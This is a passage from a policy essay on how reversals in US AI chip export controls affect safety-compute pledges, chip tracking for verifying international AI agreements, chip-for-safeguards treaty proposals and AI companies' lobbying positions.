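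Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Chip supply does not affect whether a model has reached one of those levels. But in the February 2025 edition, Google said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. If Google still takes that view, a Chinese developer with more chips and fewer precautions would give it an argument for doing less.

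### Compute set aside for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised compute.

Export rules do not explain this failure, because OpenAI could buy chips freely in the United States and, according to the reporting, chose to use them for other things. The pledge would have become less important over time even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute had grown 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world, the reserved amount would have been less than 2 per cent of the company's total two years later.

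Anthropic's early safety policy called for using a smaller share of compute, 1 per cent, to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort a potential attacker would make, because it had found that specific methods could quickly go out of date. This was a second compute commitment to end for reasons unrelated to chip policy.

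A policy reversal is most likely to affect such pledges at American companies through tariffs. Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 chips and promises 10,000 of them to safety research. If the government ended the data centre exception and a 25 per cent tariff raised chip prices by the same percentage, the developer could afford only 80,000. If it had pledged 10 per cent of its chips, safety research would get 8,000. If it had pledged 10,000 chips, it would have to set aside 12.5 per cent of its total, which would make the pledge harder to keep. Chinese developers face larger swings in supply, but they made none of the best-known pledges.

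Safety work that a company needs to run its models may be easier to protect. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This amount grows as the models do more work, and a manager cannot quietly give the chips to another team without switching the monitoring off. It is still a lot of compute, and a chip shortage would increase the temptation to monitor less.

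### Finding chips after a lapse

Reversals do more lasting damage to schemes that depend on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored data centres, ensuring that new chips go to such data centres, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. If inspectors track all new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, but every period without tracking gives them more chips to search for.

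From May 2025 to November 2026, companies could export advanced chips to Malaysia or Thailand without the licences that the Diffusion Rule would have required, so BIS has no licence applications for most of those exports. Sellers have their own records, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI dataset that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million.

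Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to establish where it is or who uses it. The data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites. Physical searches also become much harder as sites get smaller, as the next table shows. The training times in the table use the same assumptions as before.

| Size of site in H100-equivalents | What an observer can see | Days to train a model with 10^25 operations |
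|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building | 29 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 293 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 2,930 |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. ChinaTalk's central estimate of smuggled compute in China, 452,000 H100-equivalents, would fill about 45 sites of the largest size in the table or about 450 of the middle size. Satellites would probably find most of the largest sites, unless someone had tried to hide them, but very few of the middle-sized ones.

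Whether a middle-sized site could break an agreement depends on the agreement's compute limit. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed in a month. Two others set the limit at 10^27, which the same site would need about 80 years to reach.

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, which is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier. If the world adds 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, the chips sold during a one-year lapse in tracking make up 60 per cent of all compute at the end of that year, but only about 10 per cent two years later. If an agreement sets a fixed limit, however, an old chip remains just as useful for breaking it, and may become more useful as better algorithms let a developer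 do more with the same number of operations.

A return to strict rules would slow the growth in untracked chips, but it could not supply the missing records. Some records are missing because of the restrictions themselves, since smugglers avoid records under any strict rule. Reversals account for the chips that sellers would have registered if the government had kept a tracking or licensing requirement in force. Nobody has estimated how many of today's untracked chips are in this second group.

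Building tracking into chips would help, but policy would have to last much longer than chip rules have. Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. Billing records are available now, and software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use, though only where the cloud company cooperated. A secure meter on each chip to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

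The meters would need little extra circuitry. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. But a chip designer would have to pay for years of development before knowing whether any government still required the meters, and customers have no reason to want them unless they are required. Real option theory predicts that the designer will wait. If the requirement then lapsed for a year, every chip sold that year would permanently lack a meter.

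### Offering chips in return for safeguards

Several proposals would use access to chips to persuade countries to regulate AI. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that meet international safety standards could buy large numbers of advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry of chips, which could be compiled from the reports of as few as six companies, and then add audits and security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase.

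Whether a country joins depends on how much difference membership makes. Let A be the value of access to chips, C the cost of the safeguards, *q* the chance that a member keeps its access and *p* the chance that an outsider gets chips anyway. Joining pays if

(*q* − *p*) × A > C.

If promises are fully reliable, *q* is 1 and *p* is 0, so a country would accept any safeguards that cost less than the chips are worth to it. If repeated reversals lower *q* to 0.8 and raise *p* to 0.5, it will accept only safeguards that cost less than 30 per cent of what the chips are worth to it.

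Recent policy gives governments reasons to revise both probabilities. The H200 opening of January 2026 gave Chinese companies a way to get strong chips without requiring China to regulate AI more safely. In November, BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia while Malaysia was publicly working with the United States against smuggling. BIS can defend that requirement by citing the risk of diversion, but another government may conclude that cooperation does not guarantee access.

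The Diffusion Rule came closer to Belfield's bargain than any other US policy. According to Caputo, it limited most countries to a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips unless the companies there met demanding security requirements. The government withdrew the rule before it took effect. The reversal was costly for any company that had already paid for the extra security, though the company may still have benefited from better protection against theft.

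Countries that help enforce a ban have to trust the United States as well. Belfield notes that export controls depend on chip-producing countries such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Their companies give up sales to China in the expectation that American companies will do the same. If the United States lets its own companies sell to China again, those governments have less reason to accept the next request, such as the limits on chipmaking equipment that the MATCH Act would press them to adopt.

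Belfield expected US controls to have enough support in both parties to "continue for the foreseeable future". The controls have continued and their geographical reach has grown, but his prediction was less accurate about which chips China may buy. His proposal could still work after some changes of this kind, because members could update the definition of an advanced chip as technology improved. It would be hard to sustain if a member sold restricted chips to outsiders in exchange for trade concessions.

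*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also compares AI chips to nuclear material. It proposes that governments record where powerful chips are, require owners to report resales, and check that the chips stay where they should. Gaps in the records would weaken that part of the plan, as they would weaken a treaty.

Deterrence, the plan's other main element, depends less on export policy. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that if a country tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. For this threat to work, rivals need to find only the largest data centres, which are the easiest to see. But if export rules push Chinese developers into rented data centres in other countries, attacking their computers would mean attacking a third country's territory.

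### AI companies and the politics of chip controls

American AI developers' support for a chip rule may affect how long it lasts, because it offsets Nvidia's lobbying for looser controls. That support has become less dependable. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) recounts an October 2026 Politico report that OpenAI had stopped pressing for strict limits on chip sales to China. In March 2025, OpenAI had told the government that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026, its proposed framework for federal AI policy had one line on strengthening export controls and did not mention China.

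The report relies on unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists, some of whom wanted OpenAI's help with the chip bills and had reason to be disappointed. OpenAI's published documents at least partly support their account. One lobbyist attributed the change to politics, saying there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". OpenAI's financial ties to Nvidia have also grown. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026 and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease.

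This shows how a policy reversal can become harder to undo, though not that reversals caused the retreat. Companies adapt their public positions to the government in office, which leaves the previous policy with fewer defenders. Anthropic, by contrast, supports several of the chip bills, and in September 2026 it left a large trade group that was trying to soften them. Tighter controls would also help preserve the lead that one of Anthropic's own safety promises depends on.

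In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relax some export rules for AI safety testing. Tight controls can apparently hinder safety work too, and if a government put stability first and ignored such requests, it would leave a defect in the rules.

### Commitments that need less from chip policy

The best reply to these worries is that governments and companies can write safety commitments that do not depend on export rules. Laws that count computing operations already come close to this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties its main safeguards to what a model can do, so OpenAI should apply them however many advanced chips China has. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was also independent of chip policy, but the company gave it up because of competition. A commitment that ignores rivals can be hard to keep, so making it formally independent of export rules may make it less likely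 to last.

Recent proposals for shared limits avoid counting chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders likewise argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

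A limit based on a model's perplexity would apply equally to models trained on American, Chinese or smuggled chips. Inspectors could measure the perplexity of any model a company showed them, but they would still have to account for the company's computing power to know that it wasn't hiding a better one. Better design can therefore protect a commitment's terms from changes in chip policy more easily than it can protect the means of verifying compliance.

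Some reversals may also make checking easier. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also covers later changes in how a chip is used, so data centre operators have a reason to keep track of their customers. Exporters must report sales to American-owned data centres in the five newly listed countries, which will create records that did not exist before.

The rule could even recover some of the information lost in the lapse. When existing data centres apply for licences to keep their Chinese customers, BIS could require each one to declare how many chips it has, where they are and who uses them. BIS would still miss smaller sites and operators willing to break the law. But if most large operators apply, it will know more about Chinese use of foreign compute than it did before it abandoned the Diffusion Rule.
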